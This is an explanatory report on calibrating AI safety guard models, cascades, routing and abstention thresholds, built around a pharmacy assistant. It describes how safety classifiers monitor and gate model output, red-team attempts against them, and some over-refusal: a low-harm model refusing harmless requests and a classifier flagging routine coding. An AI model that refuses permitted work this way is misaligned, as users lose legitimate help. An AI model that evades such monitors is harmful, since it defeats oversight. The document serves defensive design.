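| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

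Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign content, including a sentence about how freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful content, including a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. These tendencies depend partly on the prompt. When Hu swapped the answer letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the models switched between flagging too much and flagging too little in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On the moral judgments, OLMo's miss rate fell from 80% to 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instructions reversed the direction of error only once.

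All six models were overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and a temperature of 9 turns a confidence of 0.98 into about 0.61. Temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and left the other columns unchanged.

ECE is a poor guide to the value of human review. OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B both started with an ECE of 0.125, but handing the less confident half of the cases to reviewers cut the error rate on the rest by two-thirds for Qwen and by less than a quarter for OLMo. Review still helped every model more than handing over a random half would have, which leaves the error rate unchanged on average.

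Token probabilities ranked errors best, but the models' stated confidence, on a scale of 1 to 10, was better calibrated in all six cases. Fitting a temperature can correct calibration but not ranking, so token probabilities are still the better choice where the provider supplies them.

An average ECE can hide which decisions are unreliable. For Llama, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones. About 99% of the pharmacy's messages are acceptable, so Llama's ECE on them would probably be far above the 0.37 measured on a balanced set. A temperature fitted to the balanced set would also be wrong for the pharmacy.

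#### Guard models on the same benchmark

Hu ran four guard models on six of the seven benchmarks, leaving out the moral judgments because the guards' policies do not cover them.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six general models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
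| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

The guards raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated, but two of them missed a large share of the harmful items. Many of ShieldGemma's misses fell outside its policy, which covers only four types of harm, but a company using it as a general filter would still let that content through. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. On benchmarks without known overlap, the guards' average ECE was 0.13.

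#### The cheapest moderator depends on the traffic

Hu compares the cost of the general models' mistakes with the formula

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

where π is prevalence (the share of traffic that is harmful), FA is the false-alarm rate and λ is the number of false alarms that would be as costly as one miss. Qwen2.5-32B was cheapest under most conditions. OLMo, which rarely flags anything, won when harmful content was rare. Gemma won only when harmful content was both common and expensive to miss.

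At the pharmacy's prevalence of 1%, if a miss and a false alarm each count as one error, OLMo averages 0.10 errors per message and Qwen 0.19. A moderator that flagged nothing would average only 0.01. But equal weights make little sense for the pharmacy, where missing a forged prescription is far worse than refusing a message unnecessarily. If a miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, the weighted averages are 0.23 for Qwen, 0.37 for OLMo and 0.50 for flagging nothing.

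The benchmark covers only single exchanges in English, and its main models are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, well behind the best current systems. A newer reference model, gpt-5.4-mini, had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% but still missed 19.4% of the harmful items. Its provider does not release token probabilities, so Hu could not compute the same ECE for it.

### When traffic differs from the calibration data

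The large improvements in Safety-Flag came from fitting and testing each temperature on items from the same seven sources. In an earlier audit without that advantage, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard on users' prompts, and from 11.4% to 28.0% on models' responses.

ECE varied widely around these averages. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. WildGuard's ECE on jailbreak prompts was 34.9%, even though it classified them accurately. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful content caught, was 92.8%. Calibration also varied with the model whose answers the guard was judging. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on jailbroken responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. If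 the supplier replaced the pharmacy assistant's model, a threshold that had worked before could therefore fail even though the guard hadn't changed.

Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling by fitting each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to provoke false alarms, and applying it to every dataset. On XSTest, Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. Across all the datasets, however, scaling changed the guards' average ECE by no more than 3.3 percentage points, and it made one of the best-calibrated guards worse.

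They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labeled examples. The guard first classifies a blank message, which should reveal any bias toward one label. WildGuard, for instance, gave a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe. Software then divides the probabilities for real messages by those for the blank one. This lowered average ECE on prompts by 0.2 to 2.9 points for five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses it often made calibration much worse, tripling the ECE of the guard that had been the best calibrated. For the pharmacy, a few hundred labeled messages of its own would probably help more than either shortcut.

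### Confidently wrong verdicts

A wrong verdict with 99% confidence is especially harmful because no reasonable threshold will send it to a person for review. *Safety Reconstructed* therefore measures overconfident errors, the share of all test cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. It attributes these errors partly to training guards to predict one verdict word, which can teach them to react to a suspicious fragment, such as "credit card details", and ignore the rest of the prompt. When the researchers revealed prompts a tenth at a time, ordinary guards' confidence that a prompt was unsafe often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as such a fragment appeared.

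The researchers built an alternative, LLaDA-Guard, which hides some of the words in a message and estimates how likely those words would be if the message were safe and if it were unsafe. It then chooses the label that makes the hidden words more likely. Every word contributes to the result, so one alarming phrase has less influence.

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of the 13 guards in the comparison, 0.088, against 0.138 for the largest Qwen3Guard model. It also made relatively few overconfident errors. Llama Guard 3, the best-calibrated ordinary guard, was close behind at 0.095. Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's NemoGuard had nearly the same ECE, 0.127 and 0.126, but very different negative log-likelihoods (NLL), 1.69 and 0.50. That suggests that Llama Guard 4 made some of its mistakes with extreme confidence, which has little effect on ECE because ECE averages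 the gap between confidence and accuracy. LLaDA-Guard's NLL was lower than both, at 0.33.

The researchers also had the same trained model predict the verdict word directly, which worsened its accuracy and its ranking of unsafe content. They did not report calibration for that version, so it is unclear how much of the calibration improvement comes from the new scoring method and how much from the underlying model. The new scoring method is slower because it scores three sets of hidden words under each of two labels, while an ordinary guard needs one pass.

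### How many cases the system can decide alone

Guards now also have to judge agents' logs of tool calls, which can contain the same harm as a chat message in a very different form. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UNIGUARD* that the smallest Qwen3Guard model had an ECE of 2% to 9% on ordinary prompts and responses, but 40% to 49% on agent logs and on cases with custom policies.

Researchers rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases as conversations and as logs from one or several agents, and kept the original prompt or response. They then trained the small Qwen3Guard model on all the versions. During training, the program compared the model's confidence on one version with the average probability it gave the correct label on other versions of the same case. The program penalized overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence, because a person can still review a case on which the guard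 is underconfident.

Across three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, the resulting guard had an average ECE of 7.9%, compared with 30% without the confidence penalty. Replacing the penalty with a temperature fitted on the researchers' own validation data lowered the ECE only to 18.5%. Liu and colleagues also found that a temperature fitted on one kind of data helps less on another.

Pham and colleagues then tested the effect on workload. They chose a confidence threshold on familiar data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself, and applied it unchanged to the three new benchmarks. They did this separately for the versions trained with and without the penalty.

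| Benchmark | Coverage without penalty | Coverage with penalty | F1 on decided cases without penalty | F1 on decided cases with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 34% | 73% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench (agent logs with a policy) | 42% | 78% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench (custom policies) | 41% | 76% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

At the ATBench rates, with 100,000 cases a day, reviewers would receive about 27,000 cases instead of 66,000. Staff hired to review a fifth of the traffic might cope with 27,000 but could not cope with 66,000. A threshold can also fail in a more dangerous way, by letting too many wrong answers through. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, a small model answered 90% of the questions about clear images and got 98% of those right. With the same threshold, it still answered 65% of the questions about images with heavy glare, but only 82% of those answers were correct.

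The calibrated guard decided more cases, but its F1 on decided cases was lower on all three benchmarks. Some loss is normal, because a guard that decides more cases has to decide harder ones. The uncalibrated guard could also have decided more cases with a lower threshold. The penalty clearly made coverage more predictable, but only a comparison of the two versions at the same coverage would show whether it also made the guard better at choosing which cases to hand over.

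## Sending uncertain cases to a stronger check or model

When a guard model is unsure about a message, the pharmacy can try a larger guard model before asking a pharmacist. The larger model costs more per message than the small one but far less than a pharmacist's time. Running it on all 100,000 daily messages would be wasteful, because a small guard can recognize a question about opening hours just as well. A cascade avoids most of that expense by running the cheapest model first and sending only uncertain cases to the next, more expensive one.

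### How a cascade works and what it costs

A cascade of two guard models handles each message as follows:

1. The small guard gives a verdict and a confidence score.
2. If the score reaches the threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
3. If it doesn't, the large guard reads the message, and its verdict replaces the first one.

The average cost per message is

$$C = c_{\text{small}} + r\,c_{\text{large}}$$

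where $r$ is the share of messages that the system escalates. The small guard's cost counts in full because it reads every message, including those that move on. Suppose the large guard costs 1 unit per message and the small one 0.25, and the system escalates 20% of messages. The average cost is 0.25 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.45, which is 55% less than running the large guard on everything. The saving shrinks as more messages move on. If the system escalates more than 75% of them, the cascade costs more than the large guard alone.

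*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a paper from the ICML 2026 conference, tested 18 guard models from four families on 10 benchmarks. A cascade from a 2-billion-parameter guard to an 8-billion-parameter one cost 55% less than using the larger guard alone and came within one percentage point of its accuracy. If cost is proportional to size, the cascade escalated about one message in five, as in the example above. Recalibrating the scores brought most models' expected calibration error (ECE) below 2.5%.

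At the pharmacy, one percentage point would mean 1,000 extra errors a day, as many as there are harmful messages. Before adopting such a cascade, the pharmacy would need to know whether the extra errors were false alarms or misses.

When the first model is tiny, the cascade's total compute depends almost entirely on the share of cases it escalates. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a classifier of 147 million parameters with YuFeng-XGuard, a guard model of 8 billion. With a threshold of 0.95, the cascade sent 43% of prompts and 35% of responses to the large guard, and its F1 score on unsafe content was 77.4 for prompts and 65.0 for responses. Raising the threshold to 0.99 improved these scores to 81.1 and 70.2, but the large guard then processed 62% of prompts and 58% of responses. Judging by parameter counts, the stricter setting saves a little over a third of the compute needed to run the large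 guard on every prompt. The small classifier was weakest on long outputs, inputs in several languages and difficult judgments about responses, so a service with a lot of such traffic would save less.

With a fixed threshold, the number of escalated messages varies from day to day. A daily quota, such as the 2,000 messages the small guard is least confident about, would keep the workload steady. But the software has to collect a batch before it can pick those messages, which delays replies to customers in a chat. A quota also escalates messages on days when the small guard could have handled them all.

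### Escalating doubtful or suspicious messages

The procedure above treats an uncertain "safe" verdict the same as an uncertain "unsafe" one. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the harm score from their probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash for classification.

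When Flash classified 8% of the prompts, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. False alarms on ordinary traffic counted most heavily. A cheaper setting still beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, Flash can have classified only about 2% of prompts in that setting. A cascade can beat its stronger model when the cheap model correctly classifies some cases that the stronger one gets wrong, as long as the cascade doesn't escalate those cases.

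*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A first classifier reads every exchange between user and model and sends the ones it flags, about 10% of traffic, to a second classifier that uses about three times as much compute. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share reported in the paper.

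The first classifier can flag many harmless exchanges without refusing anyone, because a flag only triggers a second check. But if it passes a harmful exchange, the second classifier never reads it. The researchers therefore set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks in their own test data. When they paid people to try to break the system, serious failures were about as frequent as with one large classifier, at roughly 0.009 per thousand attempts. The comparison is rough because there were only five such failures in one test and two in the other.

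The new system cut the cost of the previous one by a factor of 5.4. A newer second-stage model accounted for a factor of three, and the cascade for about 1.8. Most of the remaining cost was in the first stage, so the researchers added a probe there and another in the second stage, which cut the total by a further factor of eight.

### Limits on delay and false alarms

Escalation also takes time, because an escalated message has to wait for both models. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, built a cascade for Chinese questions about law and compliance, where harmless questions often contain alarming words. The first stage is a conventional text classifier on an ordinary processor. The second is a neural network with 322 million parameters on a chip designed for such models. The threshold $\theta$ solves

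$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{error} + \gamma \cdot \text{false alarm}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[T] \le T_{\max}$$

Here "error" and "false alarm" are each 1 if that mistake occurs and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the time per message. Since a false alarm is also an error, it counts 1 + γ times as much as a miss, or three times as much when γ = 2. The second part of the formula excludes any threshold that would make the average delay too long.

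In a live test on 130 messages, the cascade escalated 7, classified 129 correctly and flagged none of the 48 harmless ones. With so few harmless messages, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

| Path | Average time |
|---|---|
| First stage decides (123 messages) | 38.9 ms |
| Escalated to the second stage (7 messages) | 89.5 ms |
| Whole cascade | 41.6 ms |
| Second-stage model alone | 21.8 ms |

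The stronger model alone took about half as long as the cascade. The first stage was slow because it split the text into words and compared it with a collection of earlier messages. In an offline test that used stored results for this step, the cascade had taken 14.3 ms, less time than the stronger model.

The comparison is a little unfair to the cascade because the time for the stronger model alone leaves out the 28.8 ms it took to hand an escalated message to the special chip. If every message needed that handover, the stronger model would take about 51 ms and the cascade would be faster. The cascade also uses the chip for only 5% of messages, which matters if such chips are scarce.

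Chen gives 50 ms as a typical limit for checks of this kind. The cascade met it on average, but the slowest 5% of messages took more than 76 ms. Those delays are harmless in a pharmacy chat. If the second stage were a large model that took several seconds, the pharmacy would need to limit the delay for the slowest messages as well as the average delay.

### Choosing a model before it answers

The pharmacy could also use a small model for most of the assistant's answers and a large one for the rest. In a cascade, the small model answers first, and a check then determines whether to send the request to the large one. A pre-generation router selects a model based on the request, before either model has answered.

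The router is cheaper at the same escalated share because requests sent to the large model skip the small one. With the earlier numbers, the average cost is 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.40 instead of 0.45, plus the cost of the router. Customers with hard questions also wait for only one model. But the router has less information because it chooses a model before seeing any answers. "How long should I leave between tablets?" looks like an easy question, and only conflicting answers from the small model would reveal that it lacks reliable information about the medicine.

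Developers can also train a router directly to predict which inputs need a larger model. Lee, Lee and colleagues did this for guard models in *SafeRoute* because they observed that a small guard handles many inputs reliably and only a small fraction need the large one.

General-purpose routers have a mixed record. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared 10 routing methods using more than 400,000 test cases and 33 models. The models were good at different things, so a perfect router would have done much better than any single model. But most methods performed about the same, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. They fell short of the perfect router mostly because they failed to pick a model that could answer the question. Adding many more models helped little.

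### Four routes for one request

Some uncertain requests are better sent somewhere other than a larger model. *Confidence-Aware Routing for Large Language Model Reliability Enhancement* (Nandakishor M, 2025) describes a system that computes a confidence score from a small model's internal activations before the model writes anything, then uses the score to choose among four destinations.

| Score | Route | A question that might suit it in the pharmacy |
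|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | The small model answers alone | "What does 'twice daily' mean?" |
| 0.55 to 0.75 | The system retrieves documents first | "Does this leaflet mention drowsiness?" |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | A larger model answers | "Can I take these two medicines together?" |
| Below 0.35 | A person takes over | "Why did my doctor change my dose?" |

The score is a weighted sum of three signals. The first compares the small model's representation of the question with an embedding from a separate, trusted model, and is high if the two are similar. The second divides the variation in activations across the first half of the model's layers by the variation across the second half, so it is high if activations stabilize in the later layers. The third comes from a small network trained to predict confidence.

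On question-answering benchmarks, the system detected 74% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 9% of correct responses. Always retrieving documents performed about as well, at 71% and 8%, but it cost 2.8 times as much as the unassisted model, while the system cost 1.6 times as much.

This is thin evidence for the four routes, because the small model has only 360 million parameters and the confidence training used 72 examples. Those examples differ mainly in the kind of question. Factual and technical questions count as high confidence, matters of opinion as medium, and personal questions or questions about the future as low. The system does separate these kinds. "Explain machine learning" scored above 0.80, while "what will happen tomorrow" scored below 0.20 and went to a person, although a person could not answer it either. It is much less clear whether the score is lower for factual questions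 that the model will get wrong, and nearly all of the pharmacy's risky questions are factual. The paper gives examples of its routing decisions but does not report how often the chosen route was the best one.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Some systems instead send flagged requests to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5 is skilled enough in areas such as cybersecurity that it could help people cause serious damage. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes separate classifiers that look for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (here, large-scale extraction of a model's abilities to train a competitor). If they flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

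Routing here depends on the risk of the request, not on doubt about the answer. Fable 5 may be the model most likely to answer a virology question correctly, but for some questions a correct answer could be harmful. A score for how likely the answer is to be right would therefore be useless for this routing.

A weaker answer bothers users less than a refusal does, so more false alarms are acceptable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which the classifiers flag even requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look clearly safe. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. An updated classifier then closed a reported gap in the cybersecurity safeguards, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

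Rerouting also makes the model harder to test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the more detailed rules that now apply to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Opus 5 takes flagged requests about biology, chemistry and the development of advanced language models, and Opus 4.8 takes those about offensive cybersecurity. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from either. The classifiers also read files, search results and other material given to the model, so an attached document can trigger a switch even when the message is harmless.

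The switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who use the API have to set it up themselves. Until they do, a flagged request stops. The biology classifier covers many toxicology questions, so without the switch, a pharmacy's assistant built on Fable might not answer some questions about overdoses.

### Whether escalation improves the answer

A router can do well in a test even if its signal is worthless. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) ran into this problem in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* when they tested whether disagreement among a small model's repeated answers shows when to call a large one. They measured that disagreement with a simple form of semantic entropy.

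Semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers per question, predicted a small model's mistakes on made-up arithmetic problems with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. A rule that looks only at the number of digits and operations in the question scored 0.839 and 0.830, so sampling had no clear advantage over a simple text search.

The signal passed the same test on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The test used 250 problems and Gemma models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871, against 0.649 for a difficulty measure based on the number of steps in the reference solution. A real router would not have that solution, so beating this measure is stronger evidence than beating the digit-counting rule would have been. A second sample of 150 problems gave nearly the same result.

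Predicting that the small model is wrong is easier than predicting that escalation will help. On the hardest questions both models fail, so escalating only adds cost. The AUROC for predicting whether the large model would correct the small model's mistake was 0.734. Escalation was not useful for PopQA's questions about obscure subjects because neither model had enough knowledge to answer them. Retrieving documents would probably have worked better.

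Pishehvar and colleagues also recommend working out how much a perfect router could gain before building a real one. On GSM8K, the small model got 37.2% of the problems right and the large one 48.4%. A router that always made the best choice would have reached 57.2%, 8.8 points more than always using the large model. On the arithmetic problems, the possible gain was only 2.1 points, so even an excellent signal could not have raised accuracy much.

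The last comparison is with a router that escalates the same number of questions at random. When the system escalated the 56% of GSM8K problems with the most disagreement, accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for random escalation. The system was also more accurate than the large model alone, because the small model correctly answered some problems that the large one would have got wrong. In 4.3% of escalations, the large model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

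#### The cost of the signal

These gains came at a higher price than calling the large model every time. Suppose the small model writes $k$ answers to every question and one answer from the large model costs γ times as much as one from the small model. (This γ is unrelated to Chen's.) The router's average cost is $k + r\gamma$, while always using the large model costs γ. The router is therefore cheaper only if

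$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

The router sampled the small model ten times per question and escalated 56% of questions to the large model. Judging by size, each call to the large model cost about 12 times as much as a call to the small one. Counting a small-model call as one unit, the router cost about 16.7 units per question, 39% more than the 12 units for the large model alone. The router would save money only if the large model cost more than about 23 times as much as the small one.

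Reducing the number of samples from ten to five solved the problem in this case. The signal predicted the small model's mistakes about as well, and some settings matched or beat the large model's accuracy at a cost of 9.8 to 11.6 units. With three samples, AUROC fell from about 0.86 to 0.79. Verdict-token probabilities avoid the extra sampling, which is a good reason to use them for cascades of guard models.

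The researchers also tried to avoid sampling by looking up how the models had done on similar past questions. This worked well on the arithmetic problems, with an AUROC of 0.908, but only because similar-looking problems were equally hard. The researchers predicted the method would fail on a new dataset, and its AUROC there was 0.518, close to random guessing.

### When the inputs change

In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) tested cascades of image classifiers that sort small pictures into 10 or 100 classes. The pictures had added noise, blur or simulated weather. As in a cascade of guard models, low-confidence cases go to a larger model, in this study when the small model's confidence is below 0.7.

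On clean pictures with 10 classes, the cascade was right 92.2% of the time, close to the large model's 94.1%, and used about 60% as much energy. For 100 classes, the researchers report a tenfold energy saving. That figure is hard to reconcile with the cost formula, since the cascade sent 79% of clean pictures to the large model and should have used at least 79% as much energy as the large model alone.

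Degraded pictures caused three kinds of failure:

- **The small model kept the wrong cases.** With mild noise and 10 classes, the large model was still right 84% of the time and the small one 67%. But the small model's confidence had become a poor guide to its mistakes, and the cascade lost about 19 points of accuracy that better routing could have recovered.
- **The large model failed too.** With heavy noise and 100 classes, both models were right less than 10% of the time, so escalation had nothing to offer.
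- **Escalation dropped when it should have risen.** As pictures with 10 classes got worse from frame to frame, the escalated share fell from 51% to between 34% and 39%. Accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. The predictions also became steadier, which could easily pass for a sign of reliability.

The third failure is the hardest for an operator to notice because a falling share of escalated cases looks like good news. When Pham and colleagues gave a guard model unfamiliar agent logs, it escalated far more cases than planned, but an operator can at least see that extra work. To tell whether traffic has become easier or the small guard is wrongly confident, the pharmacy would have to check a sample of the verdicts that the guard accepted. Adversaries can also influence routing decisions, so a message that reaches the cheap model is not necessarily easy.

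#### Comparing a router with the right single model

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied routers that send each request to the model least likely to give a harmful answer. Researchers usually compare such a router with the best single model, but some choose that model from the test results, which nobody running a real service can do. A fair comparison uses the model that performed best on earlier data.

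The choice matters most when the router is tested on unfamiliar kinds of requests. The researchers used results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public benchmark, and left the test categories out of the router's training. The table shows the share of requests that led to harmful output.

| Models to choose from | Best model, chosen from the test results | Best model, chosen in advance | Router |
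|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router performs worse than the model chosen from the test results but better than the one chosen in advance. Those two models differed by 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points on unfamiliar categories in a related run, but by only 0.3 to 3.0 points when the researchers split the requests at random.

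With three or more models to choose from, the router sent every request in a given test to the same model. Nearly all of its advantage over the model chosen in advance came from picking a better single model, usually the same one as the fair baseline. The result therefore does not show that routing individual requests works.

The router stopped routing requests individually because it could no longer predict harm well. On familiar test categories, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.856, and it beat even the model chosen from the test results. On new categories, AUROC fell to 0.651. The pharmacy might therefore benefit from routing as long as customers keep asking the same kinds of questions. To test what happens when the questions change, it could leave out a topic, such as veterinary medicines, when building the router and then test the router on that topic.

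The size of the effect is uncertain. The gap for 44 models was 11.3 points when an answer counted as harmful if either of two AI judges rated it so, but 1.2 points with one of those judges alone. Only three of seven collections of safety tests met the criterion set in advance. On *LLMRouterBench*'s own data, choosing the best single model from the test results made no difference when all 20 models were available.

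Measuring only harmful output can also favor a model that refuses too often. Of the 44 models, the one with the least harmful output refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

Bhatti and Vaddina also tested 96 cascades. Sixteen produced less harm than the best options without escalation at the same planned budget, by at most 0.47 percentage points. Thirteen of the 16 also maintained performance on users' tasks, but in 12 of those 13 the advantage came entirely from the cheap model. The pharmacy should therefore test the cheap model alone before paying for a second one.

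## Setting the threshold for abstention

If the strongest model the pharmacy can afford is still unsure, the system must either act on a doubtful verdict or leave the decision to a person. The pharmacy can derive the threshold for abstaining from the costs of the possible mistakes. If it can't estimate those costs, it can limit how often mistakes may happen and use labeled data to find a threshold that keeps them within that limit.

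### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer about medicines costs the pharmacy 100 on average, counting complaints, corrections and harm to customers. Handing the question to a pharmacist costs 5, and a correct answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, giving it costs 100 × (1 − *p*) on average. That is less than 5 only if *p* is above 0.95. In general, the system should answer when

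$$p > 1 - \frac{c_{\text{hand-off}}}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

At a probability of 0.97, answering costs 3 on average, which is less than the hand-off. At 0.90, it costs 10. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so costs of 1 and 20 would give the same result. This calculation assumes that the pharmacist is never wrong. If she got 1% of these questions wrong, a hand-off would cost 6 and the threshold would drop to 0.94.

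*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives the general rule that a classifier should abstain whenever the expected loss from deciding is higher than the loss from abstaining. The rule comes from Chow, whose *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) dealt with pattern recognition systems that may reject an input.

Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, applied this reasoning to 47,837 support tickets to be sorted into eight queues. A correct automatic routing cost 0, sorting by a person cost 1 and a wrong queue cost 5, so Chow's threshold was 0.80. The main classifier was a simple statistical model based on word frequencies. Routing every ticket automatically cost 0.763 per ticket, compared with 1 for sending every ticket to a person. With a threshold chosen on separate labeled data, the cost fell to 0.472 per ticket.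 Wrong routings fell from 15.3% to 3.5% of all tickets, and the costs imply that about 30% of tickets went to a person.

The costs were illustrative, so Gupta repeated the analysis with 16 cost combinations. Abstaining on some tickets beat both simple policies in 14 of them.

### A review band between allowing and blocking

A guardrail can let a harmful message through or block an acceptable one, and these mistakes rarely cost the same. Suppose the first costs the pharmacy 200, the second costs 10, and having a pharmacist review a message costs 2. If a message has probability *p* of being harmful, the average cost is 200*p* for allowing it and 10(1 − *p*) for blocking it. A review costs 2 whether or not the message is harmful.

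| Chance of harm | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 9.95 | 2 | Allow |
| 10% | 20 | 9 | 2 | Review |
| 90% | 180 | 1 | 2 | Block |

If *p* is the probability that a message is harmful, the expected loss is 200*p* for allowing it, 10(1 − *p*) for blocking it and 2 for sending it to a pharmacist for review. Allowing therefore has a lower expected loss than review when *p* is below 0.01, and blocking does when *p* is above 0.80. Everything in between goes to a pharmacist. A message with a 2% chance of harm gets a review even though it is almost certainly fine, because the loss from allowing a harmful message is so large.

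Without reviewers, the system would need a single threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) defines it as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. Here that is 10/210, or about 0.048. At that threshold, allowing a message and blocking it have the same expected cost, about 9.5, so if a review cost more than that, no message would be worth reviewing.

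### Why these thresholds need calibrated probabilities

The limits of 0.01 and 0.80 are probabilities of harm, so they work only if the guard's scores are too. Suppose a guard gives a score of 0.005 to a group of messages of which 3% are harmful. The system allows them at an average cost of 6 per message, when a review would have cost 2. This can happen even if the guard ranks messages perfectly by their probability of harm.

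If the scores for Gupta's tickets had been calibrated, Chow's threshold of 0.80 should have given the lowest cost per ticket. On the data used to choose the threshold, however, the cost was 0.537 at 0.80 and 0.461 at 0.60. The classifier was evidently underconfident, and must have been right about 80% of the time on tickets that scored around 0.60. Applying Chow's threshold to the raw scores would have raised the cost by 16%.

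The language models in the same study had the opposite problem. GPT-4o-mini, given examples of each category, reported a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket and was right on 46%. Recalibration changed every score to 0.480, so the system sent all the tickets to people. The same happened with six of the other seven combinations of model and prompt, and the remaining one routed 19 of 1,000 tickets automatically. These models saw only the category names and at most 24 examples, while the trained classifiers had learned from 33,486 tickets, so the result reflects that way of using language models more than what they can do.

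Scores need to be accurate only near the limits, which for the pharmacy are 0.01 and 0.80. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once a probability is known to be above the upper limit, its exact value makes no difference. A message scored 0.88 gets the same treatment as one scored 0.96. The lower limit is much harder to check, because 200 messages with a true 1% chance of harm contain only about two harmful ones.

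Using several thresholds is an alternative to recalibrating. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compared the two approaches on a model that was wrong on 30.6% of items. Recalibrating and then using one threshold reduced the loss by up to 0.028 per item, counting each error as a loss of 1. Keeping the original scores and using a separate threshold for each group of items reduced it by the same amount. This is expected, because recalibrating a group keeps its items in order. The choice depends mostly on whether staff would rather maintain one threshold or a table of them.

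There is some evidence for asking the model only for a probability and applying the costs in ordinary code, rather than stating the costs in the prompt for the model to take into account. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) compared prompts with different costs on four LLM code reviewers. Each reviewer gave probabilities under a prompt with equal costs and under one with a cost of 10, and the researchers applied the threshold for a cost of 10 to both. For all four reviewers, the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt led to smaller losses. Even those probabilities were of little practical use, since the reviewers then accepted at most 2.25% of the candidates.

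### When harm is rare

Take a guard that misses 10% of harmful messages and flags 3% of acceptable ones. Of the pharmacy's 100,000 daily messages, 1,000 are harmful. The guard flags 900 of those, along with 2,970 of the 99,000 acceptable ones, so only 23% of its 3,870 flags are correct. With π for prevalence and FA for the false-alarm rate, as in Hu's cost formula for Safety-Flag, the calculation is

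$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{Miss})}{\pi\,(1-\text{Miss}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FA}}$$

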